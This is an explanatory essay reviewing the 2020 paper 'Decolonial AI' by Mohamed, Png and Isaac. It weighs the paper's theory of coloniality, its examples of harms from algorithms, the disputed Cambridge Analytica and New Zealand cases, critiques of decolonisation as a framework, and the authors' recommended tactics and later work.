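# "Decolonial AI" (2020) by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, and its critique of AI's priorities

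## What is the "Decolonial AI" paper, and what does it mean by coloniality?

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue that artificial intelligence repeats patterns of power left behind by colonial rule, and that developers who know this history can foresee some harms. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory and sister company of Google, and Marie-Therese Png was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper online on 12 July 2020. Mohamed and colleagues included a disclaimer that the opinions were their own, though VentureBeat's headline was *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*.

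The idea for the paper goes back to March 2015, when students at the University of Cape Town began protesting against a statue of Cecil Rhodes, the British mining magnate and imperialist who had given the land under the campus. Their slogan was "Rhodes Must Fall", and the statue was removed within weeks. Kessi, in *Fallism ten years on*, credits the students with setting off similar movements around the world. The journalist Karen Hao, in *The problems AI has today go back centuries* (2020), reports that the protests led Mohamed, who is South African, to wonder what colonial legacies AI research might have. He set out his first thoughts in a 2018 blog post, which grew into the paper.

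A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests against racism spread across the world, and campaigners in Oxford again demanded the removal of a Rhodes statue. "Decolonial AI" was not a response to these events, since the journal accepted it the day after Floyd died, but the protests meant that many more people were listening when it came out. Png said in Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI* that people in technology could now talk about race without risking a whole career. The paper ranked 87th on the tracking company Altmetric's list of the 100 most discussed pieces of research of 2020, which RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) reviewed. The ranking measures how much attention the paper received, not how many readers agreed with it.

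### Values, power and a health algorithm

The argument starts with a distinction from the philosophy of science. Epistemic values are standards for judging a theory as knowledge, such as whether it is consistent, whether evidence could refute it, and whether it holds beyond the cases that suggested it. Contextual values are moral, social or personal concerns. Mohamed and colleagues point to a strong consensus that contextual values have a legitimate place in science, particularly when scientists choose what to study and how to apply the results. This claim is fairly modest, because a reader can accept that somebody chose to fund face recognition, and could have funded something else, without thinking that politics decides whether a theorem is true.

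"Decolonial AI" next widens the meaning of "AI". It treats AI as both an "object", meaning the artefacts themselves, and a "subject", meaning the networks and institutions around them, such as governments that write rules and companies that promote one kind of algorithm over another. "Subject" here does not mean a machine with a point of view. Under this wider meaning, an engineer who has checked the software has checked only part of the AI. Who ordered the system, and whether the people it is used on could refuse it, are also questions about AI.

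The third step concerns codes of ethics. Medical research has a history of abuse. In the Tuskegee study, for example, US government doctors promised treatment to African-American men with syphilis but instead watched the disease run its course. Reformers responded to such abuses with the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki declaration and the Belmont principles. These produced three minimum standards for research on people: respect for their autonomy, a duty to do more good than harm, and a fair distribution of risks. Mohamed and colleagues credit these codes with shifting some power from researchers to the people they study, but add that violations continue and that critics have found the standards poor at identifying new kinds of harm or accounting for the experience of under-represented groups.

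AI now has its own ethics codes, and people disagree about what they should cover. AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in how people build and use AI, including who benefits and who is harmed. AI safety is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid dangerous behaviour. Part of that field works mainly on reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mohamed and colleagues complain that early guidelines, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, never addressed whose values they represented. Some scholars want to repair such lists by adding principles, such as a requirement that systems be explainable. Others would stop adding principles and study more closely what happens when they conflict in practice. Mohamed and colleagues are closer to the second group. They think developers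 need better methods for spotting harm, whatever principles are on the list.

Their main example at this point is a widely used commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

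The algorithm was biased because it predicted patients' costs. Its designers wanted to find people with great medical needs and assumed that sick people are expensive. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

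The case suits the argument because the algorithm worked well by some measures of accuracy. A team that tested only how well it predicted costs might have approved it, and no one needed to intend harm. Mohamed and colleagues quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who argues that coded inequity persists today because designers are not thinking carefully about systemic racism, whereas earlier generations were more open about their aims.

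Mohamed, Png and Isaac also suggest why cost became the target. They believe that large US health systems put savings ahead of fairness when choosing software. Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of a policy text from the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, and a phrase about "value for money" from Britain's National Health Service, which does not run American hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues have a plainer explanation, that cost was a convenient stand-in and seemed effective. Both accounts could be true. In either case, people chose what to measure in a society that already treated the two groups differently, and accuracy tests alone did not expose the result.

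So far, though, the argument does not depend on colonialism. An engineer who knew no colonial history could find and fix this bias by asking who gets less care. The claim that this history adds something rests on a separate body of theory.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Mohamed and colleagues use "colonialism" to mean direct rule over another people, which involves taking their territory, exploiting their labour and natural environment, and controlling their social institutions. Most of that has ended. "Coloniality" is their word for the patterns of power that remain, or, in a phrase they borrow from the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, "what survives colonialism". Cecil Rhodes's legacy is an example. In *Rhodes Must Fall*, Ndlovu-Gatsheni (2018) lists what still carried Rhodes's name more than a century after his death, including a South African university, a famous scholarship and a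 professorial chair at Oxford.

Colonialism has less visible effects than the names on buildings, and Hao gives the example of race. Europeans invented the idea of distinct races to justify the African slave trade and then the colonisation of Africa. In the United States, the effects of that idea continued through slavery and legal segregation to police brutality today. The ranking of people it produced still affects who gets stopped by the police, long after the rulers who first profited from it have gone.

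The theory's central figure is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007) he dates the beginning of the present world order to the conquest of what is now Latin America, and describes a violent concentration of the world's resources that followed from it. His name for the lasting result is the coloniality of power. It works through control of four areas of life:

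- authority, or who governs;
- the economy, including who works for whom;
- gender and sexuality;
- knowledge and subjectivity, which covers what counts as knowing something and how people come to see themselves.

The fourth is the hardest to picture and probably matters most for AI. Mohamed and colleagues regard the choice of what to include in a dataset and what to leave out as a form of power that AI researchers hold, often without acknowledging it.

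Other writers had already applied the theory to computing. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies recreate a colonising form of power by turning human relations into data and data into a commodity. They made this case most recently in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026). Mohamed and colleagues build on the argument with their own term, algorithmic coloniality, which shifts attention from how data is gathered to how algorithms across societies affect the distribution of resources, people's political and social behaviour, and existing discrimination. They apply the term to five present-day "sites of coloniality", ranging from automated decisions to international development projects.

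These definitions are ambiguous in a way that affects everything built on them. In one place, "Decolonial AI" speaks of coloniality when present-day activities have features of colonialism, which is a claim about resemblance. Elsewhere it speaks of the continuity of established patterns between coloniser and colonised, which is a much stronger claim that present patterns descend from colonial ones. A company might pay very low wages abroad because a colonial government created that labour market, or because low wages attract companies everywhere. Both cases can look colonial from outside, and it takes historical evidence to tell them apart.

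### What there is to decolonise

Decolonisation likewise has two meanings. Territorial decolonisation happens when a colony becomes independent. Structural decolonisation, the kind that concerns Mohamed and colleagues, tries to undo what colonial rule did to economics, language, culture and thought. They describe three views of what this would involve for science and scholarship.

On the decentring view, people should stop treating the West as the model and rebuild knowledge around their own histories and problems. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, for example, wanted to end the unquestioned position of English as the language of teaching. On the milder additive-inclusive view, people should keep existing knowledge but explicitly value alternatives and create places where new approaches can flourish. On the engagement view, researchers should examine science from its margins, put the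 needs of marginalised people at the centre of design, and find out whose interests research serves and whom it silences.

These views partly conflict. Someone who holds the first may want to replace a curriculum that someone who holds the second would only extend. Mohamed and colleagues do not explicitly choose between them, but their opening argument about values and power is closest to the engagement view, and it does not require giving up machine learning.

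Decolonisation can mean so many things that the word can come to mean very little. Jansen (2023), in *The problem with decolonisation*, describes what happened when South African universities tried to act on the students' demands. Jonathan Jansen, an education scholar at Stellenbosch University, and his team interviewed more than 200 academics at ten universities. The academics had no agreed definition, so they made up their own. Some took decolonisation to mean extra tutoring for disadvantaged students. Others thought it was just good teaching, and mentioned scheduling classes so that students could catch the bus home. Some white Afrikaans academics added "indigenous" examples to their courses, such as wheelbarrows in engineering. In Jansen's judgement, these examples reproduced apartheid's picture of the African as rural and traditional. His evidence is about universities, but an AI company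 that announced it was decolonising its products would have at least as much room to choose a comfortable meaning.

The theory also distinguishes between metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre of power, as London was to its colonies, and the periphery consists of the places that have less power and contest the centre's authority over their daily lives. Dependency theory adds the economic claim that the present poverty of some countries, and their continuing dependence on others, are tied to their colonial past. As Jansen sketches it, Europe takes raw materials out of Africa, processes them, and sells the finished products back to Africans.

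Jansen thinks this picture is out of date, at least for science, and doubts that it was ever quite right. His best example is the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. African scientists identified it and reported it to the world, and Western governments responded with a travel ban. He does not deny the enormous inequalities in research money between North and South, but he objects to a model in which the South only receives knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues recognise some of this danger themselves. They warn that talk of metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest", and that theorists can end up speaking for the oppressed. They propose combining the metropole-periphery model with other approaches, including economic analysis and Edward Said's "contrapuntal" method, which reads the histories of coloniser and colonised together.

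Mohamed, Png and Isaac also suggest that technology corporations could count as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. That may be a fair description of who has power over whom. But it puts a phone user in California on the periphery alongside a data worker in Kenya, and only the data worker lives in a former British colony whose economy British rule helped to form. Used this way, "metropole" means little more than "powerful organisation" and no longer refers to colonial history.

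### How history is supposed to give foresight

The paper's subtitle uses the term "sociotechnical foresight". Technology foresight is an established name for efforts to anticipate how present choices will shape the future. "Sociotechnical" means that the forecaster studies a device together with the society and institutions around it.

"Decolonial AI" uses history as a source of precedents. Colonial rule left a long record of what happened when powerful institutions tried things out on people who could not easily refuse. A developer who knows that record can notice that a planned system resembles an old case and ask the question that the old case suggests. The health algorithm illustrates how this might work, although Mohamed and colleagues do not lay out the steps this way. Anyone who knew that American medicine spent less on Black patients had a reason to ask, before the software went into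 use, whether spending was a sensible measure of need. According to Hao, Png goes further and believes that there are really no unintended consequences, only the consequences of blind spots in organisations that lack diverse representation. That is about right for the health algorithm, but it seems too strong as a general claim, since complicated systems can surprise even a diverse and well-read team.

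The method produces questions, but no probabilities or ranking of which harm is most likely. It also has no rule for deciding which piece of the past a new system resembles, so a developer with the wrong precedent in mind could look carefully in the wrong place. Mohamed and colleagues accept part of this when they write that their tactics do not lead to a conclusive solution or method. Researchers found the bias in the health algorithm by statistical analysis, when the software was already in wide use. "Decolonial AI" reports no proper test of historical foresight, in which one team would use the colonial record to write down predictions for a system before launch, and these would be compared with the predictions of a team that had only the usual technical checks.

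## Which harms does the paper call colonial, and what does the history explain?

Mohamed and colleagues sort the harms into three kinds. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems help keep one social group below another. In algorithmic exploitation, the companies and institutions around algorithms take unfair advantage of people, often those already badly off, and keep most of the benefit. In algorithmic dispossession, regulatory policies move power, assets or rights from the majority to a minority.

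None of these definitions mentions colonialism, and a government with no colonial past could cause all three harms. The paper introduces colonialism through five "sites of coloniality", which are cases of structural inequality that one can trace back to colonial rule. Colonial rule covered so much of the world for so long that this link is fairly easy to find, but it is harder to show that the link explains anything about the case.

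### The five sites

"Decolonial AI" identifies one site of algorithmic oppression, which is automated decision-making by police forces, welfare offices and identity schemes. Mohamed and colleagues mention Huduma Namba, Kenya's digital identity system, only in passing, but it is one of their best examples. Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought there, and officials have long put them through extra vetting before giving them identity cards. If people need the old card to register for the new system, the old exclusion carries over into the software. A developer who knew this history would know to ask whether Nubians could register. Nubian campaigners took the government to court over the scheme.

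One of the two sites of algorithmic exploitation is "ghost work", the online piecework of labelling images and text so that machines can learn from them. Mohamed and colleagues admit that it brings income and flexible hours, but they object to the very low pay and the lack of protection. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Julian Posada, who interviewed 38 data workers, mostly Venezuelans, describes a family in which the father had been a computer science teacher and the mother an administrative technician. Their 13-year-old son started first, labelling pictures of cars and roads on an old laptop that the government had given out to schoolchildren, and eventually earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day. The whole family joined in, and on their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20. Then the rates fell, and by the summer of 2021 they could no longer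 reach the $5 a week that one platform required before it would pay out. They told Posada they were grateful for what the work had once brought in, but they could not live on it.

The other site of exploitation is beta-testing, the ordinary practice of trying out early software on real users. It becomes exploitative when an organisation tests abroad because the law at home would forbid it, or because the country it picks has few safeguards. This is known as "ethics dumping". Its counterpart is "ethics shirking", when a company does nothing for people who are harmed beyond what the law demands.

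The two sites of algorithmic dispossession are national AI policy and international development. For policy, Mohamed and colleagues point to the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they did not think it served their interests. This shows richer countries setting the agenda, but it also shows that three former colonies were able to reject it.

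In discussing development, Mohamed and colleagues borrow the phrase "surveillance humanitarianism" from a 2019 article by the researcher Mark Latonero about Yemen, where the World Food Programme had held back some food aid in a dispute with the Houthi authorities over biometric registration. The programme wanted to stop people diverting the food, a respectable aim, but hungry people are in no position to refuse a fingerprint scan. Mohamed and colleagues want communities to help design such systems before anyone installs them.

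### Did Cambridge Analytica practise on Africa?

Mohamed and colleagues call Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that became notorious in 2018 for its use of Facebook data, "a clear example of ethics dumping." In their account, the firm developed and tested algorithmic tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British elections. They add that it chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

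The dates don't support the claim that Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Britain and the United States. Kenya voted in August 2017, after Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016 and Donald Trump's election that November, so nothing the firm tried there could have been practice for either. Nigeria voted before both, in March 2015, but by then the firm had already spent a year on tools for American campaigns.

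The evidence for this comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL, commissioned campaign software in early 2014 for that year's US midterm elections. In June 2014 they signed a contract for data that the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan was collecting through a Facebook app. The first batches, delivered that autumn, covered 2.1 million American voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million. If the tools were tested on any population, it was Americans.

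A defender of the claim could point to Cambridge Analytica's earlier work abroad. Martin Plaut, of the Institute of Commonwealth Studies, reports that a director of the firm boasted to undercover journalists of running Uhuru Kenyatta's presidential campaigns in 2013 and 2017. But the director described rebranding the party twice and writing its manifesto and probably all the speeches, which political consultants did long before machine learning. He also thought he was talking to a customer, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. The citizen-media site Global Voices notes that the firm's specific tactics in Kenya are not entirely known. A reader commenting there mentions a better example, a 2013 project in Trinidad that the *Guardian* reported in 2017. Trinidad is a former British colony and the date fits, so "Decolonial AI" would have had a stronger case if it had started with that project.

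There is also little evidence that the tools worked. Mohamed and colleagues write that investigators later found these systems to have interfered in elections and damaged social cohesion, citing Nanjala Nyabola's book on Kenyan digital politics. But messages can do that kind of damage even when they are poorly targeted. The ICO found that the firm mostly used free, common software libraries, and found no proprietary technology. The firm's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. Its own staff doubted their bosses' public claims. In Nigeria, the firm worked for supporters of President Goodluck Jonathan, who lost the election.

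Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), by a former member of the parliamentary committee that had asked for the findings, calls the regulator's letter long but narrow and criticizes it for omitting reports that the Trump campaign tried to deter African-American voters. The investigators concentrated on political uses of data linked to Kogan, so they had little reason to look at what happened in Nairobi or Lagos. Their findings weaken the claim that the firm had powerful technology, but they do not clear its conduct in Africa.

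Only part of the paper's account of Cambridge Analytica holds up. The British company did sell its services in former British colonies with weak safeguards, and Mohamed and colleagues rightly ask why the outside world paid so little attention until it became involved in Western elections. Their suspicion that the firm sought out lax rules also has some support, because the UK Information Commissioner's Office found plans, never carried out, to move its data offshore and away from the regulator. But weak regulation explains the case better than colonial history does, because the lax rules that mattered most were American. The firm could buy voter files and consumer records on some 160 million people in the United States, and it built its models there because the data and the paying customers were there.

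The New Zealand example has a more basic problem, which is that the cited research doesn't support it. Mohamed and colleagues write that the government's deployment of predictive algorithms in child welfare initially targeted Māori, the country's indigenous people. The model they cite, which Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues published in 2013, estimated the risk of maltreatment for children in the public benefit system. It never went into everyday use. In 2015 the minister responsible, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study of newborns and wrote on the proposal that children were not lab rats. The model covered families on benefits, whatever their ethnicity. Māori are over-represented among those families, so a working system would probably have flagged them more often, which is a good reason to worry about it but is different from targeting them.

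A third case in the same passage holds up better. Palantir, an American data company, tested predictive policing in its own country, on people in New Orleans who could not object. It worked with the police department and without public approval, and the burden fell disproportionately on African Americans.

### What "colonial" adds to "unequal"

Even if Mohamed and colleagues had got every date right, a reader could still ask what calling these cases colonial adds to calling them unequal or exploitative.

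Mohamed, Png and Isaac might be making a causal claim, that the harm comes from institutions colonial rule left behind. They cite some research that connects colonial history to how countries enforce labour law today, and other research that connects it to present economic inequality, so the mechanism is plausible. For ghost work, though, their evidence is largely that many of the workers live in formerly colonised places. Most poor countries were once colonised, and any industry looking for cheap labour would end up in poor countries.

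Posada studied data work across Latin America and found that most of the workers he met were Venezuelan. The immediate cause was Venezuela's economic collapse, followed by the pandemic. The collapse left one teacher selling goods on the street in Bogotá, and the pandemic then ended that work too. Posada places data work in a longer history of extraction and colonial power, which may well help to explain why the customers are in rich countries and the workers in Latin America. But that history is too coarse to explain why the work went to Venezuela in particular, since Spain had also ruled Colombia and Peru, or why it went there in this decade.

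China fits the colonial explanation less well. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2018 *New York Times* report on how cheap labour drives China's AI ambitions as evidence that labelling falls to the economically vulnerable. But foreign powers never ruled most of China, and much of this work was for Chinese companies. For their other extreme case, labelling by prisoners, the report they cite is about Finland. Both cases involve low pay and weak bargaining power, but not a coloniser employing a colonised people. One could answer that foreign empires also did China great damage, which is true, or that the whole world economy has colonial origins. The second answer preserves the theory but makes every badly paid job colonial, so the word no longer distinguishes Kenya from Finland.

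Some recent work tries to make the causal claim more exact. In a commentary on research into data and colonial history, Orit Halpern warns against broad analogies between old empires and new platforms, and wants scholars to study specific colonial regimes and their archives instead. Lim (2025), in *Anticolonial Platform Studies*, does something similar with the East India Company in British Malaya, linking the way it classified people to the way platforms now sort users and inflame ethnic conflict. A historian could check this claim because it names a company, a place and a practice. It is harder to show how the practice got from colonial Malaya into modern software, since programmers also sort people into categories simply because databases store information in columns.

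"Colonial" might instead mean that a harm resembles colonialism. This is closer to the theory of data colonialism, which Couldry and Mejias restated in December 2026. They reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. By that definition, training language models on nearly all published writing and art counts as colonial, and so does data centres' use of land and water. They insist that this is "more than a compelling metaphor".

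They were answering The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, in which the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that talk of digital empire risks being "trapped in the register of polemic rather than analysis". He points out that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people have to be told that a company is harvesting their data. Many of the supposed victims also profit, since more than half of Americans own a stake in the big technology companies, directly or through their pensions. Slobodian grants that the word "empire" can rouse people to action, but he thinks that "capitalism" and "class" explain more.

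Couldry and Mejias reply that they agree about capitalism and want to trace the colonial continuities that led to its present stage. That is a fair aim, but their two principles are too broad for it, because a definition based only on seizure and excuses would also cover the oligarchs who took over Soviet industry. But Slobodian's point about pensions applies to users in rich countries, not to a Venezuelan family earning less than $5 a week. The colonial comparison is weakest for the people who use AI products and much stronger for some of the people who make them.

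On the most modest reading, "colonial" is a prompt for questions. The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group of mostly British academics and data scientists, used the paper this way in March 2024. Members thought that "metropole" and "periphery" described global power well, and the discussion led them to problems in their own work, such as the lack of language models in Swahili, which colleagues in Nairobi had pointed out to them. They also found the theory hard to narrow down to a particular application and the language of its proposals "quite thick". On this reading, the history's failure to explain Chinese labelling matters little, because a question can be worth asking even when the answer is no. But Mohamed and colleagues also claim that a discussion of power and AI is incomplete if it fails to recognise colonial continuities, and a prompt for questions could not support that claim.

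### Is decolonisation a metaphor?

The best-known objection to using the word this way comes from "Decolonization is not a metaphor" (2012), in which Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving indigenous people back their land and control over their own lives. They object to using the word as "a metaphor for other things we want to do", such as making schools fairer. They were thinking mainly of countries like the United States and Canada, where the settlers never left. They worry that people there will feel better about themselves for "decolonising" a reading list while keeping the land.

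Mohamed quoted this argument in the October 2018 blog post that grew into "Decolonial AI". He called it an important clarification and agreed that the word "decolonisation" loses its meaning when it stands for every kind of social justice. He also questioned how useful decolonisation was as a tool, because AI researchers were already working on fairness, accountability and safety under those names. He asked for simpler language but did not reject decolonisation, and ended by saying that AI could learn from how former colonies had tried to regain control of their own affairs. The post expresses more doubt than anything in the 2020 paper, which does not cite Tuck and Yang.

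The paper contains the beginnings of a reply to the objection that it uses decolonisation as a metaphor. If colonial governments reorganised language, schooling and law, then undoing those changes is literally undoing colonialism. Mohamed and colleagues call this structural decolonisation, as distinct from territorial decolonisation. The reply works reasonably well for Kenya, which has been independent since 1963. It works badly for New Zealand or the United States, where Māori and Native Americans still have claims to land and territorial decolonisation is unfinished. Two of the paper's three examples of beta-testing come from those two countries.

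Land is also missing from the five sites. Mohamed and colleagues write about "digital territories", but none of their cases is about a mine or a data centre. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) addresses this omission by giving AI's use of minerals, energy and land the same weight as its politics and its effects on knowledge. Mollema takes "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe as a term for removing the barriers that colonial rule put up between people. Decolonising AI would then mean abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that the technology creates or reinforces.

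Mollema also answers the objection that colonialism was physically brutal and data collection is not. He replies that collecting data may not directly maim anyone, but governments use AI to find, classify and imprison people, and these uses can reasonably be compared to colonial policing. This is a good answer for police and military systems, but it does little to support the comparison for shopping recommendations.

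The trouble with disenclosure is that some borders protect the weaker side. By refusing to sign the declaration on data flows, India, Indonesia and South Africa kept the power to set their own rules about data. Slobodian thinks that, judging by history, this kind of national control is the most natural successor to empire, and he gives Brazil's push for data centres on its own soil as an example. Mollema says that only oppressive barriers should go, but the theory gives little help in deciding which ones are oppressive.

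The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a more general objection in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts decolonisation in the sense of a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects the wider project of ridding former colonies of ideas, languages and institutions because they arrived with colonial rule. He argues that Africans have chosen many of these things, debated them and made them their own, and that treating them as foreign ignores what Africans have done. Structural decolonisation is close to this wider project, so the distinction Mohamed and colleagues can use to answer Tuck and Yang leaves them open to Táíwò's objection.

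Mohamed, Png and Isaac can answer part of this objection, since they never ask anyone to give up machine learning because it came from the West. But their examples are less careful than their warnings about crude binaries. Slobodian points out that empires depended on "compradors", local middlemen who did business with the colonisers and often governed on their behalf, and that writers on digital colonialism tend to leave them out. "Decolonial AI" presents Kenya as a place where a British company, Cambridge Analytica, ran its tests. But the customer was President Kenyatta's campaign, and a history of the affair would have to explain what his party wanted from the company.

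## What does the paper ask AI developers to do, and what have its authors done at DeepMind?

"Decolonial AI" ends by recommending three "tactics" to people who build AI: a critical technical practice, reverse tutelage, and renewed affective and political communities. The names are obscure, but most of the practices they cover were already in use, such as testing a system for unfairness or documenting what a dataset contains, so one can ask what a developer would do differently and how an outsider could tell.

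### Criticism as part of the job

In 1997, Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, proposed a critical technical practice in which the people who write algorithms look for hidden assumptions in their own work and for other ways of doing it. Mohamed and colleagues add colonial history to what these people should know. They object to treating ethical impact assessments as secondary to the technical work. Under their approach, when the team behind the American health algorithm chose cost as a measure of need, it would have debated whether that was sensible. This might take an hour of a developer's week. An outsider could check it only if the team recorded the objections and what it did about them, and the tactic does not include such a record.

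They apply the practice to technical safety and to four other topics: fairness, diversity, policy and resistance.

A developer's most definite work is on fairness. Suppose a university has two departments, engineering, which accepts half its applicants, and English, which accepts a tenth. Of 100 men, 80 apply to engineering and 20 to English. Of 100 women, 20 apply to engineering and 80 to English. Each department accepts men and women at the same rate, yet 42 men get in and only 18 women. The admissions look discriminatory if we compare overall rates, but not if we compare rates within each department. More admissions data will not settle which comparison is right, because that depends on why most of the women applied to English and why English has so few places.

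Mohamed and colleagues argue that the "true" definition of fairness often depends on politics and society. They point to fairness measures that use causal models, which Isaac had worked on with Silvia Chiappa in 2018. In a causal model of university admissions, the developer draws an arrow for each way an applicant's sex might affect admission, and somebody then decides which of these are acceptable. This would take time, and it would produce a diagram that outsiders could dispute. But the paper gives developers no instructions on who decides, which is the decolonial question.

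The advice on diversity is much harder to check. Mohamed, Png and Isaac want to go beyond the usual arguments that mixed teams work better or that hiring them is morally right. They call for "diversity as a critical practice", in which organisations directly confront power and cultural colonialism. A company could announce that it was doing this without changing whom it hires.

On policy, Mohamed, Png and Isaac welcome efforts to encourage local AI development, such as United Nations support for AI policy in Uganda and Ghana, but warn that the international organisations behind them are still based in the metropoles. This is sensible advice for a UN official, but few developers will find anything in it to apply in their daily work.

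Mohamed, Png and Isaac use "resistance" to mean exposing injustice with AI itself. Irene Chen and colleagues, for example, looked for bias in medical care by studying deaths and psychiatric readmissions within 30 days. They compared patients by race, gender and type of insurance, the last as a rough guide to income. A developer at a hospital could run a similar study, and anyone could see whether the hospital published it, but the study would not oblige the hospital to treat anyone differently.

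### Who teaches whom

Mohamed and colleagues want AI developers to seek out "reverse tutelage", in which the powerful learn from the people they have power over, and suggest doing so through documentation, design and dialogue. The idea comes from the history of empire. Scholars of post-colonial studies such as Priyamvada Gopal have shown that colonised people changed opinion in the imperial centre through revolt and activism, even while it ruled them.

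Documentation is the easiest of these to check, because the developer fills in a form before each release and anyone can see whether the form exists. A datasheet records what a dataset contains and what it leaves out. A model card does something similar for a finished system, and includes how well it works for different groups. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of software that scores online comments for toxicity. People affected by the software exposed its limitations, and later releases included documented improvements.

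Under design, "Decolonial AI" includes citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, and research projects that affected communities help to run. These would change developers' routines a good deal, since the team would have to wait for other people and perhaps redo its work. An outsider could count the juries more easily than establish whether the team had listened.

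Dialogue between cultures is the paper's vaguest recommendation. Mohamed and colleagues want it because supposedly universal ethics often generalises from the dominant group. That is a reasonable worry, but they do not specify who should talk to whom, or what should happen when the two sides disagree.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac also concede that "a critical viewpoint may not have been the driver of these solutions". A company can adopt datasheets simply because it wants better data, and many engineers would. Decolonial theory could have added a rule about whose objection counts when a datasheet reveals a problem. Without that rule, the tactic is good practice that others had already recommended for other reasons.

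### Solidarity and the Deep Learning Indaba

The last tactic is for developers to replace benevolence with solidarity. A benevolent developer decides what poor people need and builds it for them. With solidarity, the people concerned would share ownership of the technology, and could contest it, obtain redress and even reverse it. The power to reverse a system after launch is the most demanding idea in any of the tactics, because it would let people outside a company overrule the company. But Mohamed and colleagues do not describe how anyone would exercise that power. They turn instead to friendship, which the scholar Leela Gandhi called a "lost trope of anticolonial thought", and to political love and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. These may well matter to the people involved, but no outsider could tell whether a team had achieved them.

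Mohamed, Png and Isaac are more practical when they recommend supporting grassroots groups, such as Data for Black Lives, Black in AI, Queer in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba. A developer could spend a week teaching at one of these groups' events, and a company could report how much staff time and money it contributed.

Mohamed was using this tactic before he published the paper. He co-founded the Indaba, a non-profit that aims to strengthen machine learning in Africa. It has members from 49 African countries, according to *Wits and the making of an AI global leader* (2026), an interview with Mohamed by Wits University in Johannesburg, where he studied engineering. The Indaba will celebrate its tenth anniversary at Wits in 2027, so it is older than "Decolonial AI" and is not evidence that the paper persuaded anyone else to adopt the tactic.

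In 2020 Engadget asked what new kinds of AI would count as decolonial. Isaac pointed to the Indaba and to Mechanism Design for Social Good, another research community. Png was unsure, and said the pressing task was to decolonise the world as it is.

### Where the authors work

In 2020 Isaac, a political scientist by training, worked on DeepMind's Ethics and Society team. He was still there in March 2021, when the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses, appointed him to its advisory board. HRDAG (2021) described him as a Senior Research Scientist working on the fairness and governance of AI. VentureBeat reported that Png had interned on the same team and had advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation.

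Mohamed, a research scientist in 2020, had risen by October 2026 to Director of Research at what is now Google DeepMind.

Isaac's current title is less certain. HRDAG's *William Isaac*, which mentions the end of his board service in 2025, and *William Isaac* from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, both still list him as a Senior Research Scientist on the Ethics and Society team. The Simons Foundation's undated *William Isaac, Ph.D* lists him as a staff research scientist, normally a higher grade. All three place him at DeepMind, but they seem not to have been updated for some time.

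Png appears to be still working on her doctorate, though her profiles are also undated. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Marie-Therese Png* lists her as a student there since October 2018 and a former Google DeepMind Scholar. She researches the AI industry's supply chains, including the minerals used in its hardware, a subject that "Decolonial AI" largely left out. Data & Society's *Marie-Therese Png* adds that she is an affiliate of that research institute and has a strategic role in the Green Screen Coalition, building alliances in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and Chile.

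Png has been closer to activism than her co-authors, and has closer ties to DeepMind than her Oxford affiliation suggests. International Curators Forum's *Marie-Therese Png* names her as a co-organiser of the 2020 Rhodes Must Fall campaign in Oxford. An Oxford Internet Institute profile describes her as a consultant for Google DeepMind and an adviser to the AI company Cohere.

### Participation as cover

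Isaac and Mohamed returned to the idea of reverse tutelage two years later, without using the term, in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). It examines participatory AI, which means involving people outside the design team in making AI systems. Abeba Birhane did the work during an internship at DeepMind, and the other six authors worked at DeepMind or Google. They support participation, but describe how it goes wrong much more specifically than the 2020 paper did.

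Their colonial example is British rule in tropical Africa in the 1920s. The British governed through local chiefs and traditional authorities, and used the chiefs' involvement to make colonial rule look legitimate. Taking part in government became a way of making local people obey. This history provides a precedent for the modern use of participation to make decisions look legitimate, and suggests checking whether the people taking part can change the decision.

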